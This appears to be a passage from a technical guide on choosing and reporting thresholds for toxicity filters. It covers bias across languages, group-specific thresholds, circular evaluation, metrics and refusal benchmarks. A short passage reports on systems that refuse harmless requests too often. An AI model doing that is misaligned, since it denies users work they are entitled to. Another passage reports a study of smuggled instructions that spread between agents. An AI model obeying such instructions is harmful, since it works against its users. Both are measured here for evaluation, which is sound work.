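A filter can meet an overall limit on its error rate and still perform badly in one language. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's acceptable answers are in English and 5% are in German. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the English answers and 10.5% of the German ones, its overall false positive rate is 1%.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

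*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) gives four pairs of sentences to show how Perspective handled the English used in India.

| Sentence | Score | Variant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for suffering Muslims | 0.67 | The same prayer for suffering people | 0.36 |
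| A complaint about "presstitutes" | 0.18 | The same complaint about "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A Hindi swearword, then "let it go!" | 0.10 | The English equivalent, then "let it go!" | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a filter would block the remark about a Tamilian (a Tamil person) and the prayer for Muslims, but allow both Indian insults. In the last pair, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, a finding that Hartmann and colleagues repeat. The Hindi word was in an otherwise English sentence, so the pair does not show how Perspective scored text written entirely in Hindi.

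Ghosh and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, but they also searched for such errors systematically. They took 73 million tweets from seven countries and picked out words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic in each country. They then substituted each word for "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person". Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the score most in templates that already had middling scores, the range where operators usually set their thresholds. Raters in India found this group of words no more offensive than a group that barely changed the scores. Raters in Nigeria did find the corresponding group more offensive, so an outsider's guess about which words are harmless can be wrong.

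German text scored too high, the opposite problem from the Hindi swearword. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher by a median of 0.085. At a threshold of 0.7, a filter would remove ten times more tweets in German than in translation. Across all the thresholds they tried, it would remove a median of about 430% more in German.

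Italian tweets kept nearly the same scores in English, so the English versions probably didn't look milder just because machine translation softened the insults. Nogara and colleagues also got similar results when they translated Italian tweets into both German and English. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English summaries of the same articles. A few exact scores accounted for more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in the model. However, nobody labelled the vaccine tweets as toxic or acceptable, so the study does not show how many of the additional German removals would have been mistakes.

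In an older example, Jigsaw's researchers reported in 2018 that an early classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements of identity such as "I am a gay man". The company later ran a public competition to reduce this bias. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure such disparities but can't explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data or what instructions they followed.

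### Equalising the false positive rates

An operator can try to correct such differences by giving each group its own threshold. In an invented example, a chatbot writes 100,000 answers each in English and German, and 1% in each language are toxic.

| Language and threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Acceptable answers flagged | Toxic answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 0.5 | 2% | 85% | 1,980 | 150 |
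| English, 0.7 | 0.5% | 70% | 495 | 300 |
| German, 0.5 | 10% | 93% | 9,900 | 70 |
| German, 0.7 | 2% | 80% | 1,980 | 200 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, an acceptable German answer is five times as likely to be blocked as an acceptable English one. Raising only the German threshold to 0.7 makes the false positive rates equal. It also lets through 7,920 more acceptable German answers and 130 more toxic ones, or about 61 acceptable answers for each toxic one. The change therefore reduces total harm only if letting a toxic answer through is less than about 61 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one.

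The gap in false positive rates depends on the threshold. In the example, it is 8 percentage points at 0.5 but only 1.5 points at 0.7. For this reason, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes measures of bias that do not depend on a threshold.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the standard account of group-specific thresholds. A decision rule meets its "equal opportunity" fairness criterion if people who merit the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group. For a toxicity filter, the good outcome is getting through and acceptable texts merit it, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. A stricter criterion, "equalized odds", also requires equal recall. The separate thresholds in the example don't meet equalized odds, because recall is 85% in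 English and 80% in German.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Each language has its own curve, and each threshold corresponds to a point on it. Equalized odds requires both languages to have the same recall and false positive rate, but their curves may meet only where the filter flags nothing or everything.

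Hardt and colleagues get around this by choosing at random between two thresholds for the same group, so that a text scoring between them is blocked with a fixed probability. This makes more combinations of recall and false positive rate possible, but none above the lower of the two curves. In the example, the operator would have to make the English filter worse, which would not help German users. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this because the poor German scores then hurt the operator, who has a reason to improve them.

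*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that such rules can treat similar individuals very differently. With randomisation, the filter might block a German answer and allow the identical answer a minute later. The filter also ignores differences between scores within the range where it decides at random.

### When the ranking is wrong

Separate thresholds work perfectly when the classifier inflates all German scores but keeps the texts in the right order. The German ROC curve then has the same points as the English one, only at higher thresholds, so raising the German threshold by the right amount removes the whole disparity.

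If a classifier ranks texts badly within a group, changing the threshold for that group will not fix the ranking. In Ghosh and colleagues' examples, the two harmless sentences about Tamils and Muslims scored 0.74 and 0.67, while the two Indian insults scored 0.18 and 0.10. Any threshold for Indian English low enough to catch either insult would also block both harmless sentences. The classifier needs to be trained on such texts labelled by people who know Indian English.

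Unequal false positive rates can also occur when a classifier is perfectly calibrated for each topic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers about politics score 0.6, compared with 10 of 1,000 answers about cooking, and all the others score 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter wrongly flags 40 of 931 acceptable answers about politics (4.3%) and 4 of about 984 acceptable answers about cooking (0.4%). The rates differ because borderline answers are more common in politics.

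The cost rule still gives both topics the same threshold, since a score of 0.6 means the same probability of toxicity in each. Equalising the false positive rates would mean allowing political answers that the operator would block if they were about cooking. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and cite a proof that scores calibrated within each group generally fail equalized odds. They also show that identical statistics can come from two situations that call for different judgements about fairness, so an operator has to know why the rates differ before deciding whether to correct them.

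The evidence suggests that German text gets inflated scores. The operator could therefore fit a separate calibration curve for each language and apply one threshold to the resulting probabilities. If the curves always rise with the score, this has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language on the original scores.

### Who is the group when nobody wrote the text?

Hardt and colleagues' main example is credit scoring, where each applicant belongs to a group. A chatbot's answer has no human author, so its group has to be defined by something else, such as its language, dialect, topic or audience.

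Language seems the easiest to identify, but people often mix languages. A language detector would probably classify the sentence with the Hindi swearword as English, so the filter would apply the English threshold. Dialect is harder to detect, but it matters because measures against toxicity can damage a model's African-American English much more than its White-Aligned English.

Grouping texts by topic can also expose the people it is supposed to help to more abuse. If the threshold were 0.7 for texts that mention Muslims and 0.5 for all others, the filter would allow the prayer that scored 0.67, but it would also allow any abuse of Muslims that scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

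Groups can also overlap. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, cites evidence of a bias in hate speech classification that particularly affects Black men, and separate checks by race and by gender could miss it. But checking every combination requires many texts. For example, ten languages, eight topics and three audiences make 240 combinations, and confirming a 1% limit on false positives with 95% confidence takes at least 299 acceptable texts for each, or nearly 72,000 in all.

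### Different uses, different costs

The case for different thresholds is stronger between products, because the harm from each kind of error depends on the product. In a children's product, an operator might consider a miss 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, which gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%, on a calibrated score. In a tool for novelists, wrongly blocking a scene might be twice as bad as letting through an unwanted insult, which gives a threshold of 2/3.

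In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) make the same argument about detectors of AI-generated text. Developers removing such text from training data may accept many false positives, while a university needs a higher threshold because it might wrongly accuse a student of cheating.

The use can also change which texts count as toxic. A villain's insult may be what a novelist asked for, so the operator should label it as acceptable when choosing the threshold. A guard model with strict and loose modes can make part of this adjustment. In a moderation team's workspace, a summary of reported posts has to show the abuse that moderators are judging, so the filter should mark the abuse without hiding it. If the same tool drafts a reply to a user, a strict filter makes sense.

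A strict threshold also makes existing biases matter more. Even the neutral version of the prayer, for "people suffering", scored 0.36 on Perspective, so a children's product with a threshold of 0.3 would block it. The operator would have to decide whether blocking such text protects children or just prevents them from discussing religion.

### The case for a single threshold

A single fixed threshold makes results from different months and products easier to compare. If the flagged share of German answers falls from 3% to 1% after the operator raises the German threshold, nobody can tell from those figures whether the chatbot has improved. A single published threshold is also easier to audit than 240, and it gives the operator fewer chances to pick the threshold that makes each result look best.

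Another argument for a single threshold is that it treats users alike, since two people whose answers both score 0.6 get the same decision in any language. But if a score of 0.6 means a higher probability of toxicity in English than in German, an English text and a German text that are equally likely to be toxic can get different decisions.

Small validation sets are a more practical reason for caution. If a filter catches 40 of 50 toxic German answers, its measured recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A filter with a true false positive rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100 acceptable answers. An operator who tries many thresholds on such a small sample may choose one that did well by chance.

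da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, kept the threshold at 0.5 for every model and category because of a problem with their validation data. They trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3's labels, a method known as distillation. The 1,585 prompts they had set aside for development were all harmful. If they had tuned thresholds on these prompts, lower ones would have increased recall without any visible increase in false positives. A fixed threshold, they write, "avoids buying recall with an unmeasured cost".

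Their results also show how much classifiers can differ in strictness at the same threshold. They measured false positives on 600 harmless prompts, many chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Small model based on Qwen2.5 | 3.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 73.6% |
| Small model based on DistilBERT | 10.3% | 77.1% |

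Training choices can also change how strict a threshold of 0.5 is. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues stopped giving extra weight to rare categories in training, another small classifier's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0% and its recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0% at the same threshold. A validation set with harmful and harmless prompts would have let them tune the thresholds while measuring both false positives and recall.

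### Testing a threshold on other data

The Gate AI protocol combines a single threshold with a check on how well it suits each source of data. Goehausen and Sousa, who wrote the protocol, use it to evaluate a detector of attacks on language models developed by their employer, Constellation Network. They choose one threshold that keeps the false positive rate across 16 public datasets combined within 1%, and apply it to every dataset. They then find the threshold that would give a 1% rate on each dataset, and calculate the standard deviation of the differences from the common threshold. A large standard deviation means that the common threshold is wrong for some datasets.

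Results for individual datasets show why such a check is useful. At the common threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of the prompts in NotInject, a set of harmless prompts, although its overall false positive rate was 1%. On a dataset of role-playing prompts, its F1 was 74.6% at the common threshold and 83.6% at a threshold with a false positive rate of 7.9%. On another dataset, of only 125 texts, a different threshold raised F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that such gains are somewhat exaggerated, because they chose each new threshold on the same texts used to test it.

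Thorat and Caines found a much larger failure when they simulated the use of two AI-text detectors on student essays. They chose thresholds using essays from their own dataset, then applied them to a different collection. The table shows the share of human-written essays that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector and threshold | Own dataset | Other essays |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fixed at 0.5 | 0.09% | 91.41% |
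| ModernBERT, tuned for a 1% rate | 0.99% | 92.88% |
| DeBERTa, fixed at 0.5 | 1.77% | 5.91% |
| DeBERTa, tuned for a 1% rate | 0.99% | 2.98% |

On the other essays, the ModernBERT detector with a threshold of 0.5 caught 85.72% of the AI-written texts but flagged human-written ones even more often. Its scores were still somewhat informative, since Thorat and Caines' ROC results imply that a threshold well above 0.5 could have caught more than 40% of the AI-written essays while flagging less than 30% of the human ones. That would still be far too many students to accuse. The DeBERTa detector did better, perhaps partly because its training rewarded high recall at low false positive rates, but it was also about three times as large.

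Toxicity filters may not fail this dramatically, but they can also be applied to text unlike the data used to choose their thresholds. Neither the fixed nor the tuned thresholds prevented the ModernBERT detector's failure. A small local test would have revealed the problem, since the detector would have flagged about 18 of 20 human essays from the new collection. Smaller changes take more labels to detect. In a sample of 300 acceptable texts, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 3% means about nine false positives instead of three.

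Hartmann and colleagues want developers to validate a classifier separately in every language it supports. An operator who adds a language could start with the existing threshold and change it only if a labelled sample shows a clear difference. The sample needs toxic answers as well as acceptable ones, because otherwise raising the threshold would always look like an improvement, and the additional toxic answers the filter missed would not be counted.

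## Which measurements should accompany a toxicity rate?

Suppose an operator filters a chatbot's answers at a threshold of 0.5, then uses the same classifier to count the remaining answers that score 0.5 or more. The measured toxicity rate will be zero, however many toxic answers the classifier missed. In the million-output example, 1,000 toxic texts would pass threshold B, and the operator would still measure a rate of zero.

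### When one classifier filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and trace it through research that relied on Perspective. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, tested the resulting classifiers against Perspective or benchmarks it had labelled, and then used Perspective to score the language models built with those labels. DExperts, a method that steers a language model away from toxic text, took both its training labels and its evaluation scores from Perspective. A model that reproduces Perspective's mistakes does well on such a test because those mistakes count as correct answers.

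Filtering the training data can conceal errors too. If Perspective removes harmless text in African-American English, the model may write less in the dialect, which will also lower the toxicity rate Perspective gives it.

A second classifier helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the filter's. Detoxify, for example, was trained on Jigsaw's data and may share many of Perspective's errors. Suppose a second classifier catches 80% of toxic texts in general. If its errors were independent of the filter's, it would find 800 of the 1,000 toxic texts that passed threshold B. But if most of those 1,000 are polite insults that neither classifier has learned to recognise, it might find only 200. It would also flag some acceptable texts, so the measured rate could be too low or too high.

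Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights. They also want anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish the model's settings and instructions.

Some new benchmarks also rely on models for their labels. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three language models label prompts, reasoning and answers as safe or unsafe, and used the majority label. People intervened only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its label. A guard model's result on this benchmark therefore mostly measures its agreement with those three models.

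### What each summary figure leaves out

F1 and recall at a fixed false positive rate each describe one threshold, while two other common measures cover all thresholds. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random acceptable one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. The area under the precision–recall curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

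| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Balance of precision and recall at one threshold | Acceptable texts that pass, and the cost of each error |
| Area under the ROC curve | How well the scores rank texts | The threshold in use, and how rare toxic texts are |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Ranking when toxic texts are rare | The threshold in use |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Toxic texts caught under a strict cap on false alarms | Precision, and recall under other caps |

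F1 depends heavily on the base rate. In TRACE, 45% of the final answers are unsafe, and PolyGuard-8B has an F1 of 84% on them. If its precision and recall are equal, its false positive rate is about 13%. In traffic where 0.5% of answers are unsafe, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 3% and an F1 of about 6%. Flagging every answer in TRACE would give an F1 of 62%, higher than ShieldGemma-9B's 58%.

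A detector can also get a high F1 by flagging heavily. In *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images, the detector with the second-highest F1 on the hardest set of images wrongly flagged 59% of the real ones. The rankings by F1 and by AUC were very different, with a correlation of only 0.35. But a detector with a high AUC can still do poorly at the default threshold. One detector had an AUC of 0.81 but a recall of only 12% at a threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly all images below that.

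AUC can be very high even when toxic texts are rare and most flags are wrong. If the ROC curve in the million-output example consisted of straight lines connecting its two ends through thresholds B and A, the AUC would be 0.97, even though more than nine in ten of the texts flagged at threshold A would be acceptable. About 96% of the area under this curve lies at false positive rates above 5%, which few operators would accept.

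The area under the precision–recall curve depends on how rare toxic texts are, so a reader needs the base rate to interpret it. *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a dataset of heart recordings, explains that a random classifier's expected area equals the base rate. An area of 0.60 is 12 times the random level if 5% of texts are toxic, but only slightly above it if half of them are.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate most closely matches the choice an operator makes. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, along with F1 and both areas under the curve, because harmless prompts dominate real traffic and even a modest false positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. However, this measurement requires many acceptable texts. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, had only 362 harmless records, so about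 four of them determined the threshold for a 1% rate.

### Higher accuracy with lower recall

The choice of measure can change which version of a guard model looks better. *Reasoning's Razor* trained Llama-3-8B to judge safety and tested it on nine sets of prompts and answers, with and without written reasoning before each verdict. Reasoning raised average accuracy from about 77% to 81%, but with the false positive rate capped at 1%, it lowered recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. If the same rates held in the million-output example, the filter would catch 2,000 toxic texts without reasoning and 690 with it.

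At the default threshold of 0.5, the version with reasoning caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. Reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so many false alarms score as high as correct detections. A threshold high enough to exclude those false alarms also misses most of the unsafe texts. Recall rose to 32.2% with a cap of 3% and to 46.0% with a cap of 5%.

The pattern has exceptions. Without special training, Llama-3-8B was less accurate with reasoning than without it (77.7% against 80.0%). On one test of whether answers about COVID-19 were faithful to their sources, reasoning raised another model's recall at the 1% cap from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model made few false alarms there.

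Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning can keep much of each mode's advantage. For Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.8% but lowered recall at the 1% cap from 36.1% to 24.1%. Averaging the two scores gave 82.2% accuracy and 33.0% recall.

Recall also depends on the form of the score. When the researchers asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, recall at the 1% cap without reasoning was 10.0%, compared with 30.6% when they used the probabilities of the verdict words. They attribute this to the coarse steps in the stated numbers, which prevent fine adjustment of the threshold.

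### How far results move with the threshold

A threshold sweep repeats a measurement at several thresholds to see whether the conclusion changes. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports one that used a program to calculate bounds on the probability that a language model will write a toxic answer. The program follows the model's most likely continuations instead of sampling complete answers. It marks a prompt as risky if it can confirm that the probability of a toxic answer is above 10%. An answer counts as toxic if Detoxify's score for it, or for any opening part of it, reaches the threshold.

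The sweep used 318 extremely toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with added instructions that encouraged abuse. The table shows how many prompts the program marked as risky.

| Model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of answers flagged as toxic, so the size of the change matters more than its direction. The largest change was for Llama, at 42 prompts, or 13% of the total. No model changed risk band, and the large gap between Qwen3-4B and the other three remained at every threshold. The order of the closest models was less stable. Gemma had more risky prompts than Qwen2.5-14B at thresholds up to 0.6 but fewer at 0.8.

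The zeros mean only that the program confirmed no risky prompts within its computing budget, not that Qwen3-4B was safe. In the paper's main test, which used varied instructions and a larger budget, the program confirmed 54 of 300.

Ordinary text may be much more sensitive to the threshold than answers to such extreme prompts. In the web text that Yocam and colleagues examined, the share classified as toxic was nearly three times as high at a threshold of 0.3 as at 0.7. A threshold sweep can't find toxic texts that the classifier scores near zero, because it uses the same classifier at every threshold.

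### Counting decisions directly

A published error rate can be wrong even when the classifier's scores are correct. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, rechecked DonkeyRail, a tool that looks for malicious instructions spreading between AI agents. The tool compares each agent's reply with the texts the agent has read. One of its 21 versions had a published false positive rate of 0.500 at a threshold of 0.5. Xiao counted the decisions and found that this version had wrongly flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless replies, a rate of 0.015.

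The tool's code had estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between the rates at the nearest available scores. This version gives every text one of only two scores. Flagging only the higher-scoring texts gives a false positive rate of 1.5%, and flagging all of them gives 100%. The midpoint between these rates is close to 50%, but no threshold produces that rate. The mistake affected all 21 versions, but it was small for one with more varied scores, whose rate changed from 2.2% to 1.9%. That version's AUC stayed at 0.998 because the mistake did not affect the ranking.

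The AUC had a different problem because a reply in its test data counted as malicious if it contained a particular phrase about role-play. Xiao instead tested whether replies made two later agents follow the smuggled instruction. The AUC was then 0.76 for separating successful replies from failed ones, and 0.53, close to chance, for separating successful replies from legitimate ones. These texts differed from those in the original test, so the change in labels may not explain the whole drop.

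Xiao also proves that a perfect AUC on one set of labels guarantees nothing about the AUC on another. Suppose a classifier perfectly separates texts labelled toxic from an equal number labelled acceptable. If a random 30% of the labels are wrong, its AUC against the correct labels is 0.7. A toxicity filter's high AUC on old comment labels may therefore be weak evidence that it can detect chatbot answers people would find abusive.

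### Tests of needless refusal

A system can get a low toxicity rate by refusing too many requests, so researchers measure needless refusal separately. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmless prompts contain alarming words. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones, according to *ORFuzz* (2025). The harmful prompts matter because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

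XSTest may have become too easy for current models, as *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) noted. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent six models 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks in August 2026. The classic tests of needless refusal were close to saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores barely distinguish one model from another. Toxicity benchmarks can also saturate, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) excluded *RealToxicityPrompts* from its comparison of benchmarks for this reason.

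A refusal can come from the model or from a separate classifier. Jordan counted blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from the models' refusals. An operator needs both counts because changing the classifier's threshold directly affects only the classifier's blocks.

Newer tests cover more situations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 prompts of 12 types and adds multi-turn conversations. *ORFuzz* includes harmless tasks that contain toxic phrases, such as counting the words in a request for bomb-making instructions. It also had people judge a tenth of the prompts it studied, since a refusal is needless only if the prompt is harmless.

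Small changes in wording can greatly change the refusal rate. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured refusals of biology research prompts under several framings. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time with the original framing and 86.7% with another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of attempts on the harmless prompts in the original framing (95% interval 30.1–54.3%). This interval is calculated as if the 60 attempts were independent, but they came from 12 prompts tried five times each. If a model tends to respond to a prompt the same way each time, the interval is too narrow.

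Because these prompts are artificial, their refusal rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. If a system refuses 20% of harmless prompts with alarming words, and such prompts make up 0.5% of real requests, they add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall rate of needless refusal. The benchmarks also measure how a system responds to requests, not how an output filter classifies answers. An operator can test an output filter by generating answers to the harmless prompts, having people confirm that the answers are acceptable, and counting how many the filter blocks. Requests to translate or quote offensive text are especially useful because an acceptable answer contains the offensive words.

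### A minimum report for filtered text

A toxicity rate for filtered text needs at least the following information beside it.

- **The classifier's version and the date of scoring.** Developers may change a model without changing its name. For a guard model, the written policy belongs here too, because changing it can change the verdicts.
- **The threshold and how the operator chose it.** Choosing a threshold on the test data makes the results look better than they will be in use. Goehausen and Sousa choose theirs from the detector's scores for texts left out of its training, and publish it so that others can check it.
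- **The base rate in the test and in real traffic.** Without both, readers cannot tell what precision to expect in use.
- **The false positive rate and the miss rate, with counts and intervals.** A single combined figure can conceal a bad rate of either kind. Counts such as 23 out of 1,500 let readers check the calculation.
- **The share of answers blocked or regenerated.** A filter that blocks everything has a toxicity rate of zero. Blocking also costs users completed tasks. Xiao estimated that if DonkeyRail blocked every reply it flagged, one model would complete 93 legitimate tasks instead of 188.
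- **Errors by group and severity.** A good average can conceal a high false positive rate in one language, or a few missed threats among many missed insults.
- **Quality and topic coverage before and after filtering.** The texts that remain may be fluent and polite even though the filter has removed almost everything about one religion. Comparing how often each topic appears before and after filtering can reveal this.
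- **Human audits of both flagged and passed texts.** Flagged texts show how many blocks were wrong, and passed texts show what the filter missed. Audits also need repeating when the filter changes, since Welbl and colleagues found that stricter filtering could weaken the match between scores and human ratings.

Confidence intervals matter most for the miss rate, because toxic texts are rare. In a random sample of 2,000 outputs with a base rate of 0.5%, about ten are toxic. If the filter catches eight of them, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval is 49–94%. The same sample gives a much more precise false positive rate. If the filter wrongly flags 10 of the 1,990 acceptable texts, the interval is 0.3–0.9%.

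Auditing both flagged and passed texts gives an estimate of recall. Threshold B flags 8,975 of the million outputs. If people label 400 of these and find 178 toxic, the filter has caught about 4,000 toxic texts. If an audit of 1% of the passed texts finds ten misses, as in the earlier example, the filter has missed about 1,000, so recall is about 80%. Because the audit found so few misses, the 95% range is roughly 69% to 89%, and this does not include the uncertainty in the flagged sample. Labelers should not see the scores or the filter's decisions, which could influence their judgment.
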